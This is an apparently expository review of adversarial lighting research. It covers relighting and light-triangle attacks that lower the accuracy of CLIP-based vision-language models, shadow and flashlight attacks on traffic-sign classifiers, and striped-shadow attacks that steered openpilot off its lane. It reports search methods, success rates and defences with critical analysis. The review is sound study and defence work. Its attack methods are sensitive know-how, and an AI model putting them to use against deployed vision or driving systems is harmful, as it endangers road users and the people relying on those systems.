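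The Beihang team treated IC-Light as a black box and searched for lighting settings with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. Each round, it draws 20 candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by how much they lower the target model's confidence in the correct label, and shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the best ones. The search runs for up to 200 rounds, so it can try as many as 4,000 relit versions of one photograph. Two penalties are meant to keep the image close to the original and the lights apart from each other. The published formula adds these penalties to a quantity that the search maximizes, which would reward distortion, so the code presumably subtracts them.

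The first targets were four versions of CLIP, a model that gives images and texts comparable embeddings and so can label a photograph by choosing the closest of 80 category names. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, later used the same 300 photographs and the same four models, but added a single coloured triangle of light instead of relighting the image. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model labelled correctly:

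| Photographs | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Three glows, random | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| Three glows, optimized | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Coloured triangle, optimized | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

Each model lost between a third and three fifths as much accuracy under random glows as under optimized ones. The Beihang team suggested that larger models might be slightly more resilient, because EVA-CLIP, the largest, lost only 14 percentage points. But it lost 62 under the triangle, so its resilience seems specific to the attack.

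The team then gave the relit images to models that write captions and answer questions. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 50% with random glows and 43% with optimized ones. OpenFlamingo's scores were 45%, 40% and 19%. Both models process images with OpenAI's CLIP, the same encoder the search had targeted. The result shows that damage to the image encoder carries through to the answers, but it is weaker evidence about models with a different encoder. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind those in use at the end of 2026.

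*Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses IC-Light. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggests two colours and a direction for the light based on the photograph, and a small program turns these into a picture that blends smoothly between the colours and guides the relighting. The Beihang team had avoided gradients because it considered IC-Light non-differentiable, but Yang's team calculated them through IC-Light, first to adjust the colours and then to edit the guiding picture pixel by pixel.

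The second stage accounted for most of the attack's effect. For captions from the model BLIP-2, a standard score for agreement with human captions fell from 1.330 to 1.136 when the attack changed only the colours, and to 0.811 with both stages, so the colours alone produced about 37% of the full drop. Once the attacker can edit every pixel of the guiding picture, the picture no longer has to look like anything a lamp could produce. GPT-4o's suggestions added little to the attack's strength, since random starting colours lowered the score to 0.829.

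### Whether the tool changes only the light

In Liu's renderer, an object's shape and reflectance are fixed inputs, so a lighting attack can't alter them. If the classifier fails, the cause is either the light or a known simplification in the renderer. A generative tool redraws the object and may alter it, as the one-step face network could.

There are signs that this happens. Yang and colleagues found that IC-Light's two standard modes, which take a text description or a background photograph, change the content of the background. They used a plain picture of light to prevent this. *PractiLight* (2025) reports a user study in which people judged how well each tool preserved the identity and style of the original. They preferred the paper's method to IC-Light and to another tool, DiLightNet, in about three quarters of comparisons. This shows that viewers noticed a difference, but not how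 much IC-Light changed the original.

The penalty for straying from the original doesn't solve this either. The Beihang team used LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a trained network extracts from them. *UniRelight* (2025) found that the relighting tool NeuralGaffer got the best (lowest) LPIPS score in its tests while barely changing the input. A low score can therefore mean that the tool barely changed the light. It also doesn't rule out small changes to details that matter for the label.

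Comparing random glows with optimized ones separates the effect of relighting from the effect of the search. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the original photographs at 3.65 on a four-point scale. Random glows lowered this by 1.09 to 1.41 points, depending on the target model, and optimized glows by 1.48 to 1.54. Most of the loss therefore came from relighting with bright spots rather than from optimizing them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the new light and how much from redrawing the image, which would require a run that redraws the photographs with their original light.

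IC-Light's output also depends partly on random noise, so the same three glows can produce different pictures. From 4,000 candidates, the search may pick one in which IC-Light happened to distort a wheel or a beak.

### Physical accuracy and cost

The makers of a rendered scene can list its errors in advance. Liu's renderer, for example, has no shadows, highlights or reflected light, though a better renderer could add them. Generative tools can draw all of these, but not reliably. *UniRelight* reports that NeuralGaffer and DiLightNet don't produce accurate shadows or reflections. It also shows street scenes in which a model trained only to relight kept the old shadows, an error that could leave a photograph with shadows from two different positions of the sun.

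Tools that relight one photograph at a time may also apply the same lighting instruction differently in each view of a scene. Liu's team could optimize one light for five views because the renderer applied the same light to each. *LightSwitch* (2025) tests for consistency between views by allowing only one brightness correction for all views of an object, whereas the usual test corrects each image separately. The Beihang attack worked on single photographs, so it does not show whether one set of lamps would fool a model from several angles.

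In its digital form, the triangle attack is the least physically realistic of these methods. It mixes the photograph with a flat colour in roughly equal parts, so a white triangle would raise a nearly black surface from a pixel value of 0.05 to about 0.53. A real lamp that doubled the light would raise it only to 0.10, because a black surface reflects little light. This extra freedom partly explains the attack's strong digital results. Zhao and colleagues also report no results for randomly placed triangles, so it is unclear how much their search contributed.

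They tested the attack with a flashlight, a sheet of coloured plastic and a paper cutout, filming ordinary objects for 5 to 7 seconds. The light caused models to mislabel objects in real video, and captioning models described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink. But the models ranked differently than in the digital test. OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest to fool digitally, with 11% accuracy, yet it was among the harder ones to fool with the flashlight. A digital ranking may therefore be a poor guide to which model is safest under a real lamp.

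Neither Liu's team nor the Beihang team recreated its adversarial lighting around a real object. Liu's evidence from real photographs comes from a separate training experiment with oranges.

Liu's attack took fewer than ten steps and a few seconds on 2018 hardware, while an earlier attack that used a neural network to imitate a renderer took 12 minutes on average. However, Liu's attack needs a detailed 3D model of every object, and the team had 75. The Beihang attack works on any photograph, but according to its supplement, it takes about 40 minutes of GPU time per image, or roughly 200 hours for the 300 photographs. That is practical for testing a model once, but it would be far too slow for adversarial training, where the search has to start again whenever the model changes.

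## Attacks that cast a shadow on a traffic sign

A traffic sign is flat, so the corners of a shape and one number for its darkness are enough to describe a shadow on it, and an attack needs no 3D model or relighting tool. Zhong and colleagues' 2022 attack uses this description and usually needs about a hundred tries per image, while the search with IC-Light can use up to 4,000.

The shadow attacks targeted two networks that other researchers had used in a well-known 2018 study of stickers on signs. LISA-CNN sorts US signs into 16 types, and GTSRB-CNN sorts German signs into 43. Each network is named after the collection of photographs it was trained on. Both take as input a small picture that contains little besides the sign.

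### Darkening a triangle

In LAB, the colour scale that Zhong's team uses, $L$ is the lightness and $A$ and $B$ are the two colour values. For every pixel of the sign that lies inside a triangle, the program multiplies the lightness by a coefficient $k$ and keeps the colour values:

$$(L, A, B) \rightarrow (kL, A, B)$$

All other pixels don't change. A $k$ of 1 means no shadow, and a smaller $k$ means a darker shadow. At $k = 0.43$, a pixel's lightness drops from 70 to about 30 on a scale from 0 to 100.

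The 0.43 is the average $k$ across the team's 400 photographs from the SBU Shadow collection. $k$ varied widely between individual shadows because it depends on the light sources, the surroundings, the material of the sign and the camera. For a physical test, the team therefore first casts an arbitrary shadow on the sign and measures $k$ there.

A $k$ of 0.43 reduces lightness by a little over half, from 70 to 30, but it removes about 85% of the light. Lightness is designed to match human perception and grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of light. A lightness of 70 corresponds to about 41% of the light from a perfectly white surface, and a lightness of 30 to about 6%. A reduction this large is plausible in full sun, when a shaded surface receives only light from the sky and its surroundings, but not under cloud.

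The model also gets the contrast slightly wrong. A real shadow reduces the light from a sign's white background and its black digits by the same factor. Multiplying lightness by 0.43 leaves about 14% of the light from a white area with a lightness of 90, but 25% of the light from a digit with a lightness of 30. This reduces the background from 12 times as bright as the digit to about 7 times as bright. A simulated shadow therefore makes digits harder to read than a real one would, so digital tests may exaggerate the attack's success.

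The model may also get colour wrong. Zhong's team apparently stored all three values on a scale from 0 to 255, where a colourless grey has colour values of 128. Dimming a surface moves its colour values toward 128. The dull colours that fill most photographs are already close to 128, so their stored values barely change, and the team could easily have concluded from its measurements that shadows don't affect colour. On a vivid red sign, a stored value of 190 should fall to about 161 in a shadow this dark, but the model leaves it at 190.

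Because $k$ is below 1, the model can only darken a sign. *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (2024) notes that extra light changes a sign's reds and causes reflections from its black areas, and that the model cannot reproduce either effect.

### Searching without gradients

The attacker wants the three corners that make the network least confident in the correct label:

$$\underset{V}{\text{minimize}} \; f_{\text{true}}\big(S(x, V, k)\big)$$

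Here $V$ is the six coordinates of the corners, $S$ draws the shadow on the photograph $x$, and $f_{\text{true}}$ is the network's confidence in the correct label. The search stops as soon as another label has the highest confidence.

Zhong's team couldn't use backpropagation with confidence scores alone, so they first tried to estimate the gradient from those scores. They moved one coordinate slightly, queried the network again, and divided the change in confidence by the size of the move. The estimates tended to vanish or explode. The team thinks this is probably because corners sit on whole pixels and a pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it.

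Suppose the program moves a corner of the shadow by a hundredth of a pixel. Usually no pixel enters or leaves the shadow, so the classifier's confidence stays the same and the estimated slope is zero. Occasionally a few pixels do, and the confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.85, which gives an estimated slope of −0.05 / 0.01 = −5. Neither estimate helps much in deciding where to move the corner next.

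Particle swarm optimization, a 1995 method inspired by flocks of birds looking for food, avoids the problem because it only compares scores. The program starts with a group of random triangles, called particles. Each particle has a position $v$ (its six coordinates) and a velocity $u$, and remembers the best position $p$ it has found. The whole group shares its best position so far, $g$. In the standard form of the method, each round updates every particle by

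$$u \leftarrow wu + a(p - v) + b(g - v), \qquad v \leftarrow v + u$$

where $w$ controls how much of the old velocity remains, and $a$ and $b$ are partly random. Take a corner coordinate of 10 with a velocity of 2, a personal best of 14 and a group best of 20. With $w = 0.5$ and $a = b = 0.25$, the new velocity is 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 4.5, and the coordinate moves to 14.5. The particle overshoots its own best position on the way to the group's, and may find something better there.

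If the swarm fails, it restarts from new random triangles, for up to five runs in total. Allowing 100 runs raised success at $k = 0.43$ only slightly, to 99.18% on the US signs and 93.22% on the German ones.

### Results on two small networks

The table gives Zhong's attack success rates and the average number of queries per successful attack. The second column is the share of light that would remain at a pixel whose original lightness was 70.

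| $k$ | Light left | LISA success | LISA queries | GTSRB success | GTSRB queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 100.00% | 27 | 97.37% | 98 |
| 0.30 | 8% | 99.73% | 38 | 95.14% | 113 |
| 0.43 | 15% | 98.23% | 91 | 90.47% | 127 |
| 0.55 | 25% | 93.18% | 169 | 84.25% | 188 |
| 0.70 | 43% | 72.71% | 293 | 66.73% | 343 |

Without shadows, the networks misclassify only 0.4% and 1% of the signs, so their ordinary mistakes hardly affect these figures. Even at $k = 0.70$, where the shadow is much weaker, the attack works on about two thirds of the German signs.

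The query counts suggest that harmful triangles are common. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels can hold about 178 million triangles with corners on its pixels, yet the swarm often finds a harmful one within a hundred queries. With very dark shadows on US signs it needs 27 on average, which leaves little opportunity to adjust the particles using each other's results. Many of those shadows would probably have worked in almost any position. Zhong's team gives no success rate for single random triangles, so we can't tell how much better the search is than choosing triangles at random.

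More complicated shapes work slightly better than triangles. In a separate comparison, nine-sided shadows succeeded on 99.59% of US signs and 97.59% of German signs, while triangles succeeded on 97.95% and 90.80%. The team kept the triangle because it looks more natural and is easier to cast.

The results cover only well-lit signs. Zhong's team removed every image in which the sign's average lightness was below 120 out of 255, because some signs were already very dark or in shadow. This makes sense for an experiment about added shadows, but it leaves out signs at dusk and under trees, where ordinary light may already make them harder for a classifier to recognize.

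The choice of networks is a bigger concern. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) found LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN much easier to fool than general-purpose image networks, though it used printed patterns that resemble graffiti or dirt, not shadows. LISA-CNN has about 0.74 million parameters and GTSRB-CNN about 16.6 million, both tiny by 2026 standards.

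Size alone doesn't explain the weakness. Pavlitska and colleagues trained both designs on US signs and moved a camera toward printed, altered stop signs. LISA-CNN predicted the attacker's chosen label in every frame, and the larger GTSRB-CNN did so in 52% to 61% of frames. A third network, with only 0.86 million parameters, never did. It contains a spatial transformer, which learns to crop, rotate and rescale the picture before the network classifies it. But when the team trained the same design on German signs, the more visible of the two attacks succeeded in every frame.

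*Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested specialised and general-purpose networks against shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions. Networks with spatial transformers resisted best, particularly against changes of light. Zhong's figures of 98% and 90% therefore come from two unusually weak networks, and a better design could lower them considerably.

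Retraining with random shadows also reduced the attack's success rates, to about 59% and 74%. In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) reduced the rate to about 22% on the German signs by also giving the network a map of the edges in each picture.

### Finding a shadow that survives a moving camera

A triangle that fools the network in one picture may fail when the camera comes closer or the real shadow turns out lighter than expected. Zhong's team prepared for this with expectation over transformation, which scores each candidate by its average effect over many altered views. The program tests every triangle on the original picture and on ten random variants of it:

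$$\underset{V}{\text{minimize}} \; \frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=0}^{10} f_{\text{true}}\Big(t_i\big(S(x, V, k_i)\big)\Big)$$

Each $t_i$ randomly combines lower resolution, different brightness, a changed viewing angle and motion blur, except $t_0$, which leaves the image unchanged. The darkness $k_i$ also varies.

Suppose one triangle lowers the confidence in the correct label to 0.05 in the original picture but leaves it at 0.90 in all ten variants, for an average of 0.82. Another triangle lowers the confidence to 0.30 in all eleven pictures. The search selects the second triangle because its average is lower, even though it reduces the confidence less in the original picture. Averaging also requires eleven queries per candidate instead of one.

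A car could still resist the attack by reading the sign in many frames and taking the most common label. If the shadow caused a different mistake in each frame, the correct label might still be the most common. So once the swarm has found a wrong label, the team runs the swarm again to raise the network's confidence in that label.

An attacker can use a shadow to make the network misclassify a 25 mph sign, but can't reliably choose which wrong label it gives. Zhong's team suspects this is because shadows can change a picture in too few ways.

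### Real shadows, and a simulated sun

In daylight, Zhong's team shaded a US 25 mph sign with a piece of cardboard and filmed it while moving closer. The network misclassified the sign in all 220 frames, 211 of them as a 35 mph sign. This is strong evidence that the attack works when a real camera films the shadow. But frames from one video look alike, so the result is closer to one successful trial than to 220. The team also drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, which a car's software would have to do itself.

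Indoors, the team lit four US speed limit signs with a flashlight in a dark stairwell and filmed each for 100 frames. The network misread 95% to 100% of the frames. The most common wrong answer for each sign appeared in 71% to 93% of frames, and for the 45 mph sign it was "signal ahead". The paper gives no error rate for the same signs without the shadow. The network was trained on road scenes, which rarely include signs lit by a flashlight in a stairwell, so some of these errors might have occurred anyway.

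These tests depended on one strong light source. A second lamp lightens the shadow, and cloud cover may leave hardly any shadow to shape. Both raise $k$, and the attack weakens as $k$ rises.

The sun's movement also complicates attacks that use sunlight, because it shifts the shadow. Zhong's team simulated this for eight German speed limit signs facing south at a latitude of 45 degrees, with a fixed card one metre away. They designed each shadow for 8:30 in the morning and drew a new image for every second from 8:25 to 8:35. The shadows made the network misread the signs for between dozens of seconds and several minutes. In one example, the network read a 30 km/h sign as 80 from 8:28:07 until 8:30:06, then as 20 until 8:30:52, and correctly before and after.

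The duration is short because the sun's direction changes by about a quarter of a degree per minute. With the card a metre from the sign, the shadow moves across the sign at about 4 millimetres per minute when the sun shines straight at the sign, and faster when the light arrives at a slant, as it does early in the morning.

Zhong's team suggests that a fixed card would work again at the same time on later days if the weather stayed the same. That is probably true for the next day or two, but around the equinoxes the sun's height at a given hour changes by up to about 0.4 degrees a day, so the shadow soon drifts from the position the search found.

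The distance to the card also affects how sharp its shadow is. The sun looks about half a degree wide, so every shadow has a soft edge that widens as the object gets farther from the sign. The edge is about 9 millimetres wide for a card one metre away and 9 centimetres for a branch ten metres away. If a sign 60 centimetres wide fills a 32-pixel picture, that is about half a pixel for the card and five pixels for the branch. The sharp triangles in the digital tests therefore imitate the shadow of a nearby card fairly well, but they are a poor match for most shadows that fall on signs by accident.

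### One shadow across thirty frames

Zhong's digital success rates come from attacks that could use a new shadow for each photograph, but a driver passing a sign sees one shadow from many distances. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) searched for a single shadow that would work throughout an approach. The German collection suits this search because it consists of 1,306 sequences, each with 30 frames of one sign. The team trained its classifier on 85% of the sequences and attacked the rest, about 196.

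The shadow is a triangle or quadrilateral with blurred edges, and its shape and darkness are the same in all 30 frames. A genetic algorithm searches for the best combination of shape and darkness, with the darkness limited to values that correspond to a $k$ between 0.3 and 0.9. It scores a population of candidate shadows, keeps the better half, and mixes and slightly alters these to produce the next generation.

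Part of the score is meant to reward low confidence in the correct label, averaged over the frames. The other part uses a second network, a vision transformer that the team first fine-tuned on traffic signs. A vision transformer gives some regions of a picture more weight than others, and an attention map shows these weights. The score rewards shadows that change this map as much as possible compared with the unshaded frame. The attack needs only confidence scores from the classifier itself, as Zhong's attack does.

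An attack counts as successful if the classifier misclassifies at least a set number of the 30 frames. The classifier's accuracy on unshaded signs was 97.3%.

| Frames misread | Triangle, confidence only | Triangle, with attention | Four sides, confidence only | Four sides, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 17 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| At least 27 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
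| At least 29 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

A single triangular shadow could make the classifier misread about half the signs for nearly the whole approach. This is well below Zhong's 90% for individual German photographs, as expected for a harder task, although the two teams used different image sizes and limits on shadow darkness.

Surprisingly, adding a second goal helps with the first. This may be because a classifier that is 99.9% sure of its answer gives the search little guidance, while the attention map still responds to small changes. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also report that the guided shadows change the picture less. In their example, a guided shadow leaves most of the "5" on a 50 km/h sign visible, while the unguided one darkens nearly half the sign.

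The printed formula for the confidence part has the wrong sign, so a search that followed it literally would look for shadows that make the classifier more certain of the correct label. The code may well be right, but if it has the same error, the comparison without attention is worthless, because that search favored the wrong shadows.

The team's treatment of distance is also questionable. The team crops every frame to the sign and enlarges the crop to the same size, so a real shadow from a fixed object would cover the same part of the sign in all 30 pictures. The program instead makes the shadow grow from frame to frame, in the paper's example from 60% of its full size to 100%. This is meant to imitate the car's approach, but cropping has already removed that effect. The team did not test any of its shadows on a real sign.

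### From a cropped picture to a car

In both Zhong's and MohajerAnsari's experiments, someone had already marked where the sign was. A car has to find the sign in a full view of the road, read it repeatedly and decide what to show the driver. There appear to be no published tests of a shaded sign on a complete detector or on a carmaker's built-in system.

Tests with printed patches suggest that attacks succeed much less often on production cars than in the studies that introduced them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four production cars from 2023 and 2024 past stop signs and 25 mph signs with patches designed to hide the signs. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the network used to design the patch, and 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two, both using the stop sign and the same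 car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The gap also appears beyond these cars. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark that places patches realistically on more than 14,000 photographed signs, found that success in simpler digital simulations does not predict how well a patch works in practice.

The cars' memory for signs may be one reason why so many patches failed. Wang and Xie's team showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute and then drove past. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed whenever the car could read the sign, because the car stores it after one correct reading.

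A shadow that makes a car mistake one sign for another is a different problem, which Wang and colleagues left for future work. If the car keeps its first reading, the shadow has to work from far away. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, a shadow on a speed limit sign has to work up close. Zhong's outdoor shadow would have worked in either case, because it worked in every frame. One of MohajerAnsari's shadows that fails in three frames out of 30 might be useless if the car relies on those three.

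The attacker also wouldn't have the confidence scores that the attack relies on, because a car's dashboard shows the speed limit without the network's confidence in it. The attacker would have to design the shadow using another network and hope that it also fools the one in the car. Zhong's team didn't test whether this works.

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, argue that weathered signs are a more serious threat than shadows. They rate shadow attacks low for frequency and duration, while rust and peeling paint stay until somebody repairs the sign. The ratings are the team's own judgement, not measurements, but they fit Zhong's simulation, in which a harmful shadow lasted a few minutes at most. They apply to shadows that someone has shaped on purpose, not to the ordinary shadows that fall on signs every sunny day.

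### Shadows that imitate lane markings

The most complete test of shadows on driving software used shadows on the road surface. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised in 2026) describes a slotted canopy that casts a large shadow containing bright stripes on the road. A genetic algorithm determined the shape and position of the stripes, and three lane-detection networks wrongly identified them as painted lines.

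The team blames steps that remove shadows before lane detection, since these can treat anything bright inside a shadow as normal road surface. The tests don't isolate those steps, though, and the software may be fooled simply because a long, thin, bright stripe on dark asphalt looks like a lane marking.

The team also tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in simulation. Fooling the detector with a single false line was not enough to move the car, because openpilot recovered by relying on the kerb or the real markings. Two parallel stripes, however, made it accept a false lane. With stripes 35 metres long, the simulated car left its path in 93% of the tests, which covered three road situations at five speeds from 10 to 60 mph.

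The team also ran a test with a real car, a 2022 Honda Civic with an add-on device running openpilot. The car followed the stripes out of a mock lane and hit cardboard barriers. This is stronger evidence about driving than a video with boxes drawn by hand, because the software had to find the lines by itself and steer. But it was a single demonstration on private ground, and the lane was only 1.6 metres wide, which is narrower than the car. A normal lane is about twice that width, so the software may have been less likely to follow the real lines than it would be on a normal road.

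People watching simulated drives rarely noticed the stripes, missing them in 80% of trials in clear weather. They also reported something unusual 14% of the time in videos without stripes, so the attack only slightly increased the number of such reports.

Combining information from several frames helped more than cleaning up single images. A standard tracking method, which predicts the lane's position from earlier frames, stopped the software from accepting the false line in 58.5% to 68.0% of the cases that had fooled the detectors. Extreme image compression did so in 39% to 45%, but it lowered image quality so much that it would probably interfere with normal driving.

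## Attacks that add sunlight or lamplight to a traffic sign

A shadow can remove only the light already falling on a sign, but a mirror or flashlight can add far more than that. In *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (2024), Teng-Fang Hsiao and colleagues use a round spot of light to attack sign recognizers, including the two small networks that the triangular shadow fooled.

### How a bright spot erases detail

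For one colour channel, the value of a pixel is roughly

$$\text{pixel} = \min\big(1,\; \text{exposure} \times \text{reflectance} \times (\text{existing light} + \text{beam})\big)$$

Pixel values are capped at 1, the brightest value the camera can record. A shadow reduces the light and keeps pixels below the cap, so a sign's white background stays brighter than its red border by the same factor. A strong beam raises both to the cap, so the camera records them as equally bright.

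Suppose the white background reflects 80% of red, green and blue light, the border reflects 60% of red and 8% of the other two, and the exposure and existing light are both set to 1. If the beam adds nine times the existing light, the background turns pure white and the border turns pale pink (1, 0.8, 0.8). At twelve times, the border also turns pure white, and no later processing can recover the border. Automatic exposure may prevent this, but only by darkening the rest of the sign.

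How much a beam can brighten a sign depends on the light already reaching it. A flat mirror can add at most as much light as direct sunlight, so it can only about double the light on a sign that already faces the sun. A sign in the shade might get a tenth as much light, and there the same mirror could make a spot about ten times as bright. At night, a flashlight can easily be brighter than all the other light reaching the sign. Road signs also have a coating that sends light back toward its source, so a spot looks brightest to a camera near the lamp.

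The shadow attack described darkness with one number, but added light has a colour and a pattern of fading from the centre of the beam to its edge. It also weakens with distance, so a headlight twice as far away delivers about a quarter as much light.

### Learning the look of the light

Hsiao's team leaves most of these properties to a neural network, the light generator. It takes a photograph $x$ and a mask $M_P$, which is 1 inside a circle and 0 outside, and produces the change to add to the photograph:

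$$x_{\text{sim}} = x + G(x, M_P), \qquad P = (m, n, r)$$

The attack searches only over the circle's centre $(m, n)$ and radius $r$. The generator learns the light's brightness, colour and fading during training, by minimizing the mean squared difference between its output and a picture of the same sign with the light on it.

For the digital tests, the team made those pictures by hand. They picked four photographs of each type of sign, adjusted their lightness and colour values until the spot looked natural, and then drew spots at random positions and sizes. The digital results therefore show how the networks respond to the team's idea of sunlight or lamplight rather than to measured light.

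For the physical tests, the team filmed each sign with and without the light. A program then marked the pixels whose colour differed clearly between the two videos. Black lettering changed so little that the program missed it, so the team blurred the marked area to fill the gaps. They then retrained the generator briefly on that sign. An attacker who copied this method would have to shine the light on the sign and film it before planning the attack.

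### Estimating a gradient from queries

Zeroth-order optimization climbs a function using only its values, without any derivatives. The attacker estimates a gradient δ the way Zhong's group tried to for its triangles, by nudging one parameter at a time and querying the network again. The circle then moves a fixed distance γ in that direction:

$$\delta_j = \frac{\ell(P + h\,u_j) - \ell(P)}{h}, \qquad P \leftarrow P + \gamma\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

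Here $h$ is the size of the nudge and $u_j$ changes parameter $j$ alone. Suppose the loss is 0.40 with the circle at its starting position. Moving it 2 pixels to the right raises the loss to 0.52, a slope of 0.06 per pixel. Moving it 2 pixels down instead lowers the loss to 0.24, a slope of −0.08 per pixel. The combined slope has length 0.10, so a step of 5 pixels takes the circle 3 pixels right and 4 pixels up.

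Gradient estimates had not worked for the triangles. Hsiao's team plotted the loss for a circle of radius 10 at every position on one photograph and found slopes that a search could follow, but also flat areas. When the estimated gradient is too small, the search restarts from a random circle.

With three parameters, each step takes about four queries, so 120 queries allow about 30 steps. The team reports that this method at first reaches a slightly lower loss than particle swarms and random restarts, but a higher loss than both as queries accumulate. However, the team also notes that a higher loss after 120 queries hardly ever produces more wrong answers.

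### What lies behind the 70%

The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 70% on all the digital data, but the full results vary much more than that figure suggests. In the table, CNN-1 is GTSRB-CNN for German signs and LISA-CNN for US signs, and CNN-2 is a second, more accurate design that the team trained on each collection.

| Photographs | Network | Accuracy before | Success, 40 queries | 120 queries | 400 queries |
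|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, day | CNN-1 | 91.5% | 50.4% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| German, day | CNN-2 | 98.5% | 49.2% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| German, night | CNN-1 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| German, night | CNN-2 | 98.8% | 85.6% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| US, day | CNN-1 | 99.9% | 76.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| US, day | CNN-2 | 99.9% | 63.8% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| US, night | CNN-1 | 99.2% | 76.1% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
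| US, night | CNN-2 | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

So 70% is the lowest success rate at the largest number of queries. At 120 queries, which the team chose for its other tests, success rates range from 61% to 99%.

The team sorted photographs by average lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, labeling those from 10 to 30 as night and those above 60 as day, and dropped the rest. A sign photographed in deep shade during the day could therefore count as night, and signs of medium brightness are missing.

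Dark signs are easier to attack, probably in part because the same spot of light stands out more on them. They may also be harder for the networks to classify even without an attack. The team excluded the darkest pictures because the networks already classified them with low confidence, and some of that uncertainty surely remains at a lightness of 15 or 20.

Hsiao's team finds the jump at night only on German signs, and suggests that US signs don't show it because many of the US training pictures were taken at night. In the table, CNN-1's failure rate on US signs rises by only 5 points at 120 queries, which is consistent with this explanation. But CNN-2's rises by 26 points, nearly as much as on the German signs, so I don't think night pictures in the training data can fully explain the difference.

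The search also succeeds quickly. After forty queries, enough for about ten steps, the attack has fooled the networks on 49% to 94% of pictures. This speed may mean that, as with the triangles, many spots do damage wherever they land, but the paper gives no success rate for a single random circle.

The team also compared shapes on 100 pictures from each collection, again with 120 queries. Circles succeeded on 81.3% of German pictures and 63.2% of US pictures, while triangles succeeded on 68.8% and 29.5%. The team suggests that perfect circles are rare in the training data. Another possible explanation is that a triangle has six coordinates, so each step takes about seven queries and the search gets half as many steps as it does for a circle. That can't fully explain the gap, because five-sided shapes have ten coordinates and still beat triangles. The circle's 63.2% on US signs is also below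 all four US results at 120 queries in the table, so the choice of pictures clearly matters a lot.

### A mirror by day and a flashlight by night

In physical tests, Hsiao's team shone light onto four traffic signs in use on its campus, reflecting sunlight with a round mirror by day and using a flashlight after dark. The network misread all four signs in both conditions. It mistook a "general caution" sign for "right-of-way at the next intersection" with confidences of 62% and 99%, apparently for the mirror and the flashlight respectively.

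This shows that the simulated spots can be close enough to real ones to plan an attack. But the test covered only four signs, and the paper shows photographs of the successes without giving a success rate over a whole video, which Zhong's group did report for its cardboard shadow. There was also no control with randomly aimed spots, so we can't tell whether the search adds much over pointing a flashlight anywhere at a sign in the dark.

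### Shadows and light on the same networks

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because each team picks its own pictures and limits. Khan and colleagues avoided this by testing digital shadows, local patches of light and simulated obstructions on the same recognizers, using the German signs and a second collection called PTSD. The attacks often succeeded. The team proposes countermeasures based on targeted changes to the training images and on which features of a sign matter most to the network.

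Pavlitska and colleagues found that spatial transformers give the best protection, especially against changes of light, but the table above doesn't fit well with that. CNN-2 comes from a public code repository that they also used for their spatial-transformer network, so it is probably the same design. By day it resisted Hsiao's spots only 4 to 9 points better than CNN-1 at 120 queries, and on dark US signs it did 11 points worse. A spatial transformer can straighten and crop a sign, which doesn't remove a white spot from the middle.

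Another comparison covers larger networks. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, made attack images against GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN and showed them to four general-purpose networks that had played no part in the search. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are convolutional networks from 2015, and Swin-T and ViT-B/16 are transformers from 2021 and 2020. The table gives the percentage of signs that each one read correctly:

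| Network | German, unaltered | German, added light | German, shadow | US, unaltered | US, added light | US, shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 75.8 | 61.4 | 99.3 | 48.4 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 | 73.8 | 56.7 | 98.6 | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| Swin-T | 99.5 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 98.7 | 40.8 | 60.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 98.9 | 43.3 | 60.2 |

For all four networks, shadows do more damage than added light on German signs but less on US signs. This difference could come from the signs or from the two networks used to make the attack images. ViT-B/16 has more than 100 times as many parameters as LISA-CNN and still loses 56 points to added light on US signs, so the weakness isn't confined to tiny networks. Nobody tested random spots, so it's unclear how much of the damage comes from the attack transferring and how much from the ordinary effect of a bright patch.

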